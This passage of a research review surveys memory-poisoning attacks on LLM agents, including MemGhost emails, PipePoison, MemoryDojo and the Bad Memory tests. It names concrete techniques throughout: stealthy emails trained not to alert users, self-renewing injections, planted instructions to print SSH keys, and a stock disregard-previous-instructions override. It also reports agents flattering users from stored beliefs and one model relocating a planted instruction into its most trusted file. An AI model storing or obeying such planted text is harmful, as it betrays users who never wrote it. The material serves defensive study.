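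The checks also covered only the write stage. They show that a document could put a false memory into the products people were using in spring 2026, but they did not measure how often those products would later have acted on it.

### One email to a personal agent

A document usually reaches an assistant because the user uploads it, but an email can arrive without the user doing anything. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents that read their users' inboxes, and introduces a benchmark, WhisperBench, and an attack, MemGhost.

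Each of WhisperBench's 108 cases has an inbox of ordinary messages plus one from the attacker, a false fact or preference that the attacker wants the agent to store, and a question the user asks in a later session. The messages travel through a real mail server, and the agent fetches them with a real email tool. The false memories concern health, money, the accuracy of information, computer security and everyday tasks.

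MemGhost is a small language model that writes the attacker's email. The researchers trained it on a local imitation of a personal agent, rewarding emails that planted the memory without alerting the user. It then had one attempt at each of 56 cases not used in training, with no feedback from the target.

Zhang and colleagues define end-to-end success more strictly than others in this field. The agent must store the false memory and later act on it, and its reply when it reads the email must not reveal the attack. The table separates background runs, which a scheduler starts, from foreground runs, which the user requests.

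| Model | Background: stored | Background: end to end | Foreground: stored | Foreground: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

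The paper is inconsistent about which harness produced the Sonnet figures. Its results section places all six models on OpenClaw, but its abstract attributes the 71.4% to the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code. The implementation notes confirm that the abstract is right. Zhang and colleagues built their own personal agent with the SDK for both Sonnet models because Anthropic restricts how other agents can log in to its service. The gap between 87.5% for GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for Sonnet 4.6 therefore reflects a difference in harness as well as in model.

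The 87.5% success rate covers only false memories already shown to change the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that had an effect. This makes sense for testing whether an email can deliver a memory, but it removes most of the memories that would not have affected GPT-5.4 anyway. If none of the discarded memories would ever have worked, the success rate across all 200 would be about 47%. The test also begins with the email already in the inbox, so it doesn't account for spam filters.

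### Why background runs hide more

In a foreground run, the user asks for something, such as an inbox summary, and reads the answer. Agents tend to report what they have done, so the answer may mention that a memory has changed. The user can then ask why or undo the change.

When an agent runs in the background, no one is waiting for its answer. The user may have told it weeks earlier to check for urgent mail every hour, and wants to hear from it only when there is some, so some harnesses discard routine replies. OpenClaw drops a reply if it contains a fixed acknowledgement meaning "nothing needs attention" and no more than 300 characters of other text, so the user could miss a short remark about an updated preference. Hermes has a similar convention, while NanoClaw, a lighter alternative to OpenClaw, delivers every message the agent sends.

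Zhang and colleagues judged whether an attack was hidden based on whatever text the agent produced, even if the harness would have discarded it. Even so, all 56 of GPT-5.4's background runs gave no sign of the attack, compared with 82.1% of its foreground runs.

MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every planted memory in the foreground, but only 21.4% of the attacks stayed hidden because the model's private reasoning leaked into its replies, which accidentally protected the user. The researchers note that planted memories may become harder for users to notice as developers train agents to work quietly and report briefly. Asking for more detail can help. When the user's request also told the agent to list its actions, end-to-end attack success against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw dropped from 75.0% to 1.8%, though the agent still stored 67.9% of the false memories.

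In both kinds of run, the share of attacks that stayed hidden equaled the share that Sonnet 4.6 stored. This suggests that Sonnet either stored the planted memory without revealing the attack or exposed the attempt, much as in the tests with documents. An attacker who targets Sonnet therefore runs a real risk of alerting the victim.

### The gap between hand-written and optimised attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran the same 56 cases with five hand-written attacks, most of them based on techniques from 2022 and 2023. One consists of just the instruction, another adds an order to disregard what came before, and a third contains a false statement that the original task is finished. The researchers adapted all five by adding a request that the agent save the false memory silently.

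None of these attacks succeeded end to end against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, in the foreground or the background, and none got the false memory stored even once. Both models seem to have recognised the attacks, which may explain the failures. Sonnet 4.6's replies revealed the attempt in every run, and GPT-5.4's did so in at least three quarters of runs. An instruction to forget earlier instructions, or to keep something from the user, is suspicious whatever else the email contains, and developers have had years to train models on such examples. MemGhost's reward penalised anything that alerted the user, so its emails avoid those signs.

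None of the 56 attempts with hand-written attacks succeeded, but the true success rate for these texts could still be as high as about 5%, and we can infer almost nothing from this result about other texts. On the same cases, with the same models and harnesses, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% and 71.4% of the time in background runs. A developer who had tested only the hand-written attacks could truthfully have reported that none succeeded, and a customer might well have concluded that the agent could safely handle an inbox unsupervised.

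A test that uses some optimisation can still be unreliable. The researchers also tried an automated search that revised each email up to 50 times against the imitation agent. In background runs, it succeeded in 40% of cases against GPT-5.4 and in none of 20 against Sonnet 4.6. A tester relying only on this result would have judged Sonnet 4.6 secure against optimised attacks as well.

In document tests, Pulipaka and colleagues compared their optimised passage with an earlier attack that hides the false memory in an invented user review. For behavioural goals, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the false memories from the reviews and 99.8% of those from the optimised passage. Sonnet 4.6 stored 0.0% and 64.2%, respectively. In a smaller test with 30 cases, the researchers phrased the same request in five styles, and GPT-5.4's average write success ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% across them.

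A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the developer explains how hard the testers tried, what they knew about the system and whether they could revise their text. Fixed attack texts are still useful for catching old weaknesses that return and for comparing versions of a model. They also still work on some models. The plainest of the five hand-written attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast in 78.6% of background runs.

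### Attacks on unfamiliar systems

An attacker who publishes a web page can't know which agents will read it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this uncertainty hinders the attacker.

Improving an attack at one stage can damage it at another. In a test of four earlier attacks, extra wording meant to help retrieval reduced write success from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the memory system was less likely to preserve the attacker's main claim. Rewording during storage then removed some of the helpful terms, so the retrieval rate was 77.9%, compared with 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store. Their own attack, PipePoison, repeatedly tests a text on the attacker's copies of agent systems and revises it to fix whichever stage is failing.

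Tests of the PipePoison attack covered 300 tasks with 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, all running GPT-5.4. The planted text arrived as one of three results from a tool. Each agent already had 1,000 genuine memories, including the correct answers to the test questions, so the false memory had to compete with true ones. When the attacker's copy matched the target, PipePoison succeeded end to end 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack.

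Without any planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases. This control is needed because an agent might recommend the attacker's product anyway, which would otherwise be counted as a successful attack.

The averages also confirm that multiplying stage rates can give the wrong end-to-end rate. Write success was 76.1% and the retrieval rate was 94.2%, which multiply to 71.7%. The end-to-end rate was higher, at 73.4%, even though it also includes any loss at the use stage. This is possible only if the memories that kept the attacker's meaning were retrieved more often than the rest.

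When the framework or memory system, the language model and the embedding model all differed from the attacker's copies, success fell to between 58% and 64%. Further optimisation raised success to 91% on systems that matched the copies, but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on these unfamiliar systems, because the text became too closely fitted to the copies. Success also dropped from over 70% to about 50% with ten tool results instead of one, because the other material diluted the attack. An agent that reads many sources before it saves anything is harder to attack than one that reads a single page, but it still isn't safe.

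### Harness, judges and model age

Pulipaka and colleagues showed that an attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of a model, because it also depends on the set-up around the model. In 100 cases, they gave each of three models the system prompt, memory tool and document format of the others. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the ChatGPT-style set-up, 3% with the Claude-style one and 1% with the Gemini-style one. Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 36% of cases with its own set-up and 77% with the ChatGPT-style one.

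The GPT models' near-perfect write success is thus partly due to ChatGPT's instructions and tools, and Sonnet's resistance is partly due to Claude's. The model also matters, since Sonnet still stored fewer injected memories than GPT-5.5 or Gemini when all three used the ChatGPT-style set-up. The 3% rate does not prove that Claude's set-up would protect GPT-5.5 in practice. The researchers swapped the set-up without searching for a new attack on each combination, so the rate may be low because the attack text no longer suited the set-up.

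MemGhost's success rate varied less with the harness. Zhang and colleagues trained the attack on an imitation of OpenClaw, but they report that with GPT-5.4 its emails also succeeded in 80.4% of background runs on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes.

All three groups used language models to judge whether an attack had worked. Zang and colleagues checked theirs against three human experts on 800 records and found 93% to 95% agreement. Errors in 5% to 7% of judgments would hardly affect a success rate of 73%, but they could account for much of a rate of 2% or 3%.

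The definition of success matters more. For behavioural goals, Pulipaka and colleagues counted any detectable influence on the answer as a success. By that standard, Sonnet 4.6 used the planted memory in 35.5% of conversations, across related and unrelated requests. The memory materially shaped the answer in 22.5% of conversations, so more than a third of the counted uses were slight. An unwanted brand mention and changed medical advice can each count as one success, although no harm to a real person was measured in either case.

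The tested models are also no longer the newest, and later ones that resist injection better within a session may store fewer planted memories too. These experiments give mixed evidence of progress. On the same harness, background write success fell from 92.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 73.2% for Sonnet 4.6. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, write success for behavioural goals stayed above 99%, and the use rate for related requests rose from 42% to 54%. A fair test of GPT-6 Astra would also need an attack developed against Astra or a similar model, not the emails that worked on GPT-5.4.

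## How long does a planted memory last, and does the memory design matter?

Most experiments on planted memories test only one later session. A real agent runs many, and each adds memories that can displace the planted one or repeat it. Yang and colleagues built the MemoryDojo benchmark to follow one poisoned tool result through up to 60 sessions in five memory systems. The planted text affected later tasks in all five, but much more often in some than in others.

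### One poisoned result per run

MemoryDojo has 155 task sequences built from AgentDojo's four domains. In 93 of them, every task comes from the same domain, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless chat.

Each task is a separate session. The harness retrieves memories before the task and puts them in front of the user's request. Afterwards it gives the memory system a record of the session, including tool results. The record leaves out the retrieved memories, so the system doesn't save an old entry again just because the agent read it.

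In each run, the researchers add the attacker's text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and don't interfere after that. The attacker's goal might be for the agent to transfer $10, send a particular email or recommend a certain hotel. A later task counts as affected if the agent carries out the goal during it, and a run counts as affected if at least one later task is.

The researchers compared plain attack text with text that another model had optimised separately for each memory system. That model received a description of the system and feedback from practice tasks, including whether an attempt had failed at storage, retrieval or use. The table shows results for the single-domain sequences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna running both the agent and the memory system. Each cell gives the rate for plain text, then for optimised text.

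| Memory system | Runs where text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% / 97.9% | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% / 100% | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% / 95.7% | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% / 77.4% | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
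| Memora | 97.9% / 98.9% | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

The storage and retrieval columns include fragments that kept only part of the attacker's meaning, so they overstate how often a usable instruction survived. Like MemoryDojo, *MemSecBench* (2026) supports comparisons between memory systems.

### Why the five designs give different results

A-MEM and Memora retrieved the planted text most often, and both can return much of the original session. In MemoryDojo, A-MEM saves each session as a note and returns up to five notes, counting linked neighbours. If a note matches the user's request because of the legitimate task it records, A-MEM also returns any attacker's text in that note.

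*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects related information in a single entry, such as one for all the dates in a project's timeline. Short cues connect entries that share a subject, and each entry links to an episode, which holds the source text or a summary of it. In one MemoryDojo run, a search returned 12 facts and seven linked episodes. The poisoned episode had not matched the request, but it entered the context because a harmless fact linked to it.

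Graphiti also keeps the source text, but it usually doesn't show it to the agent. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that a search returns short summaries and the facts that a model has extracted from the source text. MemoryDojo's version returned ten facts. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include that text.

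This protection depends on the search settings. According to Zep's *Graphiti*, every fact can be traced back to its source episode, and a developer who passed those episodes to the agent could bring back the attacker's text. Graphiti may also be weaker against false facts than these results suggest. Like Mem0's graph version, it marks an old fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it, so a planted claim about a supplier's bank account could displace the true one. MemoryDojo didn't test this because its goals were mostly actions.

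Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store anything from the text, probably because its extraction step keeps short facts and drops the rest. The failure rate depended on the model doing the extraction. With the same optimised text, Mem0 stored something from it in 77% of runs with Luna and 94% with GLM-5.3 Flash. The tested version could only add facts, unlike the one Chhikara and colleagues described, so it could not remove a planted fact when the user later contradicted it.

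Letta's design comes from *MemGPT*, which Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) based on the way operating systems move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk. In MemGPT, a small block of important facts is always in the context, and the agent searches larger stores for everything else. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes the same split in Letta, along with background processes that periodically reorganise the stored memories.

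Planted text in Letta's core block is present in every later session, whatever the user asks for. That probably explains why the two rates in the table are so close for Letta with plain text, at 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of later tasks affected. An attack that worked at all seems to have worked in most of the remaining tasks. With A-MEM, attacks affected far more runs but only about a fifth of later tasks.

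The ranking of the systems partly held with other models. With all four models tested, Graphiti had the smallest share of later tasks affected, while the shares for A-MEM and Memora were consistently high. Letta's share varied much more, from 46.3% with Luna to 4.9% with GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers had optimised the attack text against Luna, so the lower rates for other models may underestimate what a tailored attack could do. The systems also returned different amounts of text, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of the rest of their design.

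### Persistence and propagation

A planted memory can last in two ways. One is persistence, in which the system later retrieves an entry that it wrote or changed when the agent first read the attacker's text. In one Letta run, an instruction to send an email entered the core block in session 1 and was still there, at the top of the retrieved memories, before session 20.

In propagation, a later write puts the attacker's content into a new entry or adds it to a previously harmless one. Suppose an agent with A-MEM retrieves the false preference about invoices and sends the attacker a copy of an invoice. A-MEM then saves the record of that session, including the sending of the copy, as a new note. The next search about invoices can return two notes that support the false preference, and the second describes something the agent really did.

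Planted content spread to later memory entries in all five systems. Of the sessions that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these later entries with plain text, depending on the system, and 37% to 63% did with optimised text. The original entry usually came back as well, but with Graphiti, 17.5% of such sessions retrieved only later entries, so deleting the original would not have been enough.

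Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way. An agent that carries out the attacker's goal leaves a record of it, so a more successful attack would produce more copies even if the copies had no further effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to delete the copies in some runs and compare the results.

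### Retrieved but not acted on

The agent usually didn't act on the planted text even when it was in the context. Plain text affected about a quarter of the tasks that retrieved it in four of the systems, and 14% with Mem0. The gap between retrieving the text and acting on it was even wider for some other models. GLM-5.3 Flash with Letta had the optimised text in its context in every later task and carried out the goal in 15% of them. GPT-5.4 mini with Graphiti retrieved it in 38% of later tasks and acted on it in 0.3%.

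Optimisation improved this last step most. For Letta, the retrieval rate rose by only seven percentage points, but the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 24% to 64%. A developer who measured only how often planted text was retrieved would have missed most of the difference between the two attacks.

A test that stopped after the first session would have been misleading too. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal immediately in 25.3% of runs with plain text and 19.4% with optimised text, but in later tasks the optimised text was twice as effective as the plain text. The same reversal occurred with Graphiti and Mem0. This is to be expected because the optimiser chose text for its effect on later tasks, but an attacker would have good reason to do the same.

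### Across many sessions and kinds of task

The mixed sequences test whether a planted memory affects unrelated tasks, such as a travel booking when the attacker wants a bank transfer. Planted memories affected 10.9% to 38.1% of later tasks in the same domain as the attacker's goal and 0% to 6.4% of those in other domains, with Graphiti at 0%.

Retrieval explains only part of this drop. A-MEM returned the planted text in 82% of tasks within the domain and 66% outside it, but the share of those retrievals that had an effect fell from 27% to 5%. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar difference between related and unrelated requests. The rare successes outside the domain may also be riskier for an attacker, since a bank transfer during a hotel search should be easier to notice than one made while paying bills.

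With A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the share stayed at around 15%, and the planted text was still retrieved in more than half of later tasks. This fits Letta's design, because a core block doesn't have to compete with other memories in a search.

The evidence for the longest delays is thin. Only six of the 31 mixed sequences continue for more than 30 sessions after the attack, although the researchers ran each with four different goals. The benchmark also measures delay in sessions, not days. Sixty sessions could take one user a busy week and another several months, and a memory system that deletes entries by date would treat the two cases differently.

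### After 50 sessions of harmless history

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which is realistic only for a new user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier attack. Its developers reported that over 95% of attempts entered memory, but the paper argues that they tested it mostly in idealised or controlled settings.

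To test a fuller memory, Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with an average of 48 harmless conversations, about 500 messages in all. They then ran the mixed sequences, with the attacker's text in the first task as before.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: no history | Later tasks affected: with history | Runs affected: no history | Runs affected: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
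| A-MEM | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 14.29% | 0.00% | 37.90% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the planted text. It mainly reduced how often they retrieved it, because there were now many harmless entries they could retrieve instead. For A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate fell by at least 30 percentage points, while the chance that a retrieved entry had an effect stayed at about 12%.

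Memora's two figures look contradictory, since about one task in 19 was affected but nearly half the runs were. They have different denominators. Running 31 sequences with four goals each gives 124 runs, with 2,596 later tasks between them, or about 21 per run. The percentages correspond to

138 / 2,596 = 5.32% of later tasks

56 / 124 = 45.16% of runs

The 138 affected tasks were spread over 56 runs, at two or three each. Whether the number of affected tasks or affected runs matters more depends on the harm. A biased hotel recommendation in one task out of 21 is a nuisance, but an attacker who wants a password needs to succeed only once.

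Letta went from the largest share of tasks affected to none. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core block and how it summarised new information, so the planted text seldom got a permanent place. The text was still in the store in 96% of runs, and the agent retrieved it in 7.9% of later tasks but never acted on it.

This doesn't show that Letta is safe in general. An agent with an empty memory was highly vulnerable, and planted text that does reach the core block stays in the agent's context. The optimiser was also trained only on runs that began with an empty memory, so an attacker who trained it on a full one might produce text that Letta promotes. With only 31 distinct sequences and no successes, the true success rate could still be several percent of runs.

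A separate test gives some support to the idea that earlier memories protect Letta. When the researchers planted optimised text halfway through the single-domain sequences instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta. But it rose slightly for Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%, so a fuller memory doesn't reliably protect every design.

### Instructions that renew themselves

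An attacker can also try to stop a planted memory from disappearing. *Zombie Agents* tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash on two simple kinds of memory. One was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent text, up to a fixed length, so an ordinary injection disappears once enough new text arrives.

The renewing version includes an instruction to visit the attacker's page again. Each visit brings a fresh copy of the text into the window before the old one drops out. The text stayed in memory throughout a test of more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, while ordinary injections all disappeared. Unlike a normal planted memory, the renewing version needs the attacker's page to stay online. A monitor could also look for the repeated visits, and blocking the page would stop the renewal.

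The other memory was a searchable store of 3,000 entries. The attacker put the instruction inside sentences on many common subjects, so that almost any request would resemble at least one copy. About 240 copies entered the store, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. They made up roughly 8% of the store but 23 of the top 50 search results, even for unrelated requests.

That result depended on an agent that was much more exposed to the attack than MemoryDojo's. Before the test, the agent went through 300 tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page, so the number of copies is weak evidence of what one page visit or email could do. The result is more relevant to an agent that regularly consults the same compromised website.

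### What a better memory costs

*Zombie Agents* also compared ways of processing an agent's experience before storing it. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when a model first turned the history into reflections or refined lessons. Condensing the text evidently removed many of the planted instructions. But those instructions were long and conspicuous, and MemPoison, an attack built to survive this kind of selection, usually succeeded.

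Condensing also removes things the user wants to keep. *MemMachine* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which systems that compress heavily are cheaper to run but risk losing important details. MemoryDojo's results suggest that the same trade-off affects security. After the runs with a long history, the researchers asked each agent a question about the old conversations. A-MEM answered 76.9% correctly and Memora 75.0%, compared with 65.2% for Letta and 64.4% for Mem0. The two systems with the best recall were also the two in which the attacker's text affected the most later tasks.

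## Why does an agent treat stored files and preferences as the user's word?

Once planted text is in an agent's context, the harm it can do depends on how much authority the agent gives it. Under the role scheme, an instruction on a web page has no authority, but the same instruction in a memory file or a list of preferences can count as coming from the user, who may never have seen it.

### Authority by location

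An agent should usually obey its memory files. A developer who writes in CLAUDE.md that the tests must run before every commit doesn't want to repeat or justify the rule in each session. The harness therefore loads the file before the user types anything, and the agent uses it to interpret every later request.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, assemble a context. They describe each source of text by its content, role and scope. The role is a tag that marks the text's priority. From highest to lowest, OpenAI's tags are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The scope is where the text applies, which may be one session, one project or everything the user does on that computer.

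The harness assigns text a role and scope based on where it found the text, not who wrote it. A web page enters as tool output and disappears when the session ends. If the agent copies a sentence from that page into the user's main memory file, later sessions in every project load the sentence with the file's higher role. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, so a line planted there gets the user role. Developers train models to give more weight to higher roles, so an agent that follows the planted line is doing what it was trained to do. Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal sense of who is speaking depends more on style than on role tags, but a line written like a user preference would still seem to the model to come from the user.

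A stored line doesn't show who wrote it. Version-control software may record who changed what in a shared file, but a harness usually loads only the text. The missing author is only part of the explanation, though. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored claims that the user had never made or endorsed, so the claims gave the models no permission to act. The models still acted in 50.3% of cases when the memory left out the source, and in 40.5% when its wording included the source.

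### Preferences and facts

A false preference is harder for an agent to check than a false fact. If the agent's memory contains a new bank account for a supplier, it can often compare the number with old invoices or suggest that the user ring the supplier. No document can settle whether the user likes aisle seats, though, because only the user knows. Past behaviour helps a little, but people change their minds, and ten window-seat bookings don't prove that the user still wants a window seat.

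An agent could ask the user to confirm a stored preference, but people store preferences so that it doesn't have to ask. An odd preference may also be weaker evidence of tampering than an odd company rule, because preferences don't need reasons and plenty of users have odd habits. Only the user could recognise a false entry, and they may not remember every passing remark they made over the past year.

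The distinction between the two isn't clear-cut. In the invoice example, the user's supposed wish is a preference, but the agent could still look up whose address it is. The agent has less to look up in other cases, such as the prompts Microsoft found in which companies asked assistants to remember them as trusted sources.

A memory system can also record a false preference without anyone lying. The tests by Zhan and colleagues include cases where the system records an outside suggestion as the user's preference, or the assistant's own suggestion as the user's decision. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory design in which an agent may report a web page's claim but never adopt it as the user's preference.

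False preferences may be harder to spot, but attempts to bias the agent's choices rarely succeeded in the June 2026 cross-session experiment.

### Genuine memories in the wrong place

Agents also misuse memories that nobody planted. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of stored memories and then a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question, and the median failure rate was 53%. In another 200, the question called for a neutral answer, but the memories included a belief or self-image that could lead the model to flatter the user. The median failure rate in those cases was 97.8%.

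One common mistake was to apply the user's characteristics to somebody else, as if a vegetarian's friend must be vegetarian too. The stored content caused most of the failures with unrelated memories. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failure rates fell by a factor of two to twelve.

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers misused a memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, which Pulipaka also led, planted memories influenced at most 6% of unrelated conversations. Its questions weren't chosen to make the model connect them to a memory, which probably explains much of the difference. *PersistBench* covers only chat, so it doesn't measure what an agent with tools would do.

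Models can't ignore their memories altogether, because users want them to remember. The benchmark has 100 further cases in which a good answer depends on a stored memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate with unrelated memories, at 4%, but missed or only partly used helpful ones in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of the helpful cases and 18% of the unrelated ones. When the researchers supplied only memories that closely resembled the question, failures with unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%.

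The finding about beliefs is the most useful to an attacker. Even without an attack, most of the models deferred to a stored belief when an objective answer called for something else. A false belief that gets into memory would presumably receive the same deference. Tests of planted memories therefore need genuine ones for comparison, since some of the influence they measure could come from any stored memory.

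### What Claude Code and Codex did with planted instructions

In *Bad Memory*, released in July 2026, Gadgil and colleagues tested agents whose files already contained the harmful text. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small code library, notes on coding and personal finance, and files on how the agent should behave. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The user then made an ordinary request, either for a new search algorithm or for advice on everyday spending.

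The researchers planted each of three instructions in the file where it would look most natural:

- **Credential theft:** a coding file that loads automatically required every new Python file to read and print the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The instruction presented this as part of a licence audit.
- **Vulnerable library:** notes on coding preferences called for an old version of a library with known security flaws.
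- **Brand promotion:** a general behaviour file required the agent to recommend an American Express card in any answer about finance.

The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, in ten trials per cell.

| Model | Credential theft | Vulnerable library | Brand promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
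| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 never wrote the code that exposes the private key, but it recommended the credit card every time. Code that prints a private key is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a model can refuse without knowing who wrote the instruction. A preference for one credit card is harmless if it's the user's own but advertising if someone else planted it, so GPT-5.5 would have had to doubt where the preference came from to refuse. The two instructions were also in different files, which might explain some of the gap.

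The Claude models mostly resisted the card, and their replies suggest how. Both pointed out that it contradicted a brand-neutrality rule elsewhere in the workspace, and Haiku added that it didn't fit the user's existing cards. The agent could therefore check this preference against another the user had recorded, but many real users won't have recorded one. Opus also treated the instruction's insistent wording as a sign of injection, but an attacker could easily tone that down. Gadgil and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

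Opus did much worse with the library. It installed the old version in nine trials and noticed the security flaws only in the tenth. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction in the same test but didn't carry it out, so its 0% doesn't show resistance. In one example it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the installation to the user.

Ten trials give only a rough idea of the true rates. A true rate of about 26% could still produce no successes in ten. Haiku wrote the key-reading code in eight of ten trials here and in six of ten when the researchers repeated the set-up at the start of a longer test.

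### Refusing without removing

Each of the longer tests had three sessions on the same files. A planted instruction could take effect in the first session, the second was an unrelated task, and the same or a different planted instruction could take effect in the third. At the end, the researchers checked whether the planted text was still in the files. The table shows averages across the attacker's goals. When the two instructions were different, the researchers counted the text as present only if both remained.

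| Model | Same instruction: success | Same instruction: still present | Different instructions: success | Different instructions: still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% | 52.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 41.6% | 40.0% |

Opus was among the models least likely to do what the attacker wanted, but it was the most likely to leave the injected text in place. In one reply about the card, it identified the rule as a probable injection, ignored it, recommended deleting it and asked whether to do so. Opus removed the rule in only one of ten runs, compared with four for Haiku.

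An agent has good reason to ask before deleting a suspicious rule, because if it deleted every rule it found suspicious, it would eventually delete a genuine one. Opus was more careful than its instructions required, since the workspace's behaviour file told it to make routine updates without asking. But if the user doesn't reply, or skims past the warning at the end of a long answer, the suspicious text stays.

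The next session may run on a different model. Given the same file, Haiku wrote the key-reading code in eight of ten trials and Opus in none. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a user close to a usage limit may switch to a weaker model, and an agent may hand part of a task to one. Even with the same model, each session gives the attack another chance. If sessions are independent, a model that refuses an instruction 90% of the time still has about a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten sessions.

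An attack that worked once can also make the next one easier. Haiku wrote the key-reading code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of third sessions. By the third session, the project could already contain a file with that code, which the researchers think made the instruction look normal. Haiku's installation rate for the old library fell from 80% to 10%, but only because it saw that the library was already there.

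The Codex models were better at cleaning up after credential theft. The key-reading instruction survived in none of GPT-5.2's ten runs and two of GPT-5.5's. Both models also added a rule to AGENTS.md against code that exposes secrets. An agent can therefore repair the damage using the same ability to edit memory that can cause it.

An agent may be less likely to follow a subtle attack if it has already seen a blatant one. When the library instruction came first, Opus followed it in seven of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in five. Neither model installed the library when the credential instruction came first. The researchers suggest that the credential instruction made the models suspicious. The security rule GPT-5.5 had written for itself may also have helped.

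### Are memory files harder to poison than other memories?

Gadgil and colleagues could not reliably use outside content to make the agents overwrite these files. But in other experiments, such as the ones with documents in *Hidden in Memory*, most agents readily stored planted text.

The kind of write probably explains part of the difference. Editing a file of standing instructions changes something the agent treats as the user's, whereas saving a note is routine. In some systems, notes are saved by a separate model whose only task is to pick out what seems worth keeping. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested models that write memories, using prompts that didn't ask them to track sources. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B summarised content from outsiders, 99% of the resulting memories presented that content as the user's history, an established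 workflow or something else with similar authority. Most of the models tested were small and older, so newer ones may do better.

The attacker's effort also affects whether an attack works. Optimised attacks such as MemGhost have succeeded where hand-written ones failed. *Bad Memory* gives no success rates for its exploratory attempts to overwrite the files.

Later evidence supports this. Li and colleagues built working attacks on all 12 harnesses they studied, including Claude Code and Codex. The attacks moved outside text into a source with a higher role or a wider scope. The researchers identified 282 vulnerable sources, though these include skills, settings and directory names as well as memory files. The study shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't measure how often an ordinary web page would succeed. New versions of Codex and Gemini CLI have since reduced the risk.

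An attacker may not need the agent's help to tamper with its stored files. A script can change them, as in Cisco's demonstration, or a developer can copy in a poisoned one.

### Memory files and insecure code

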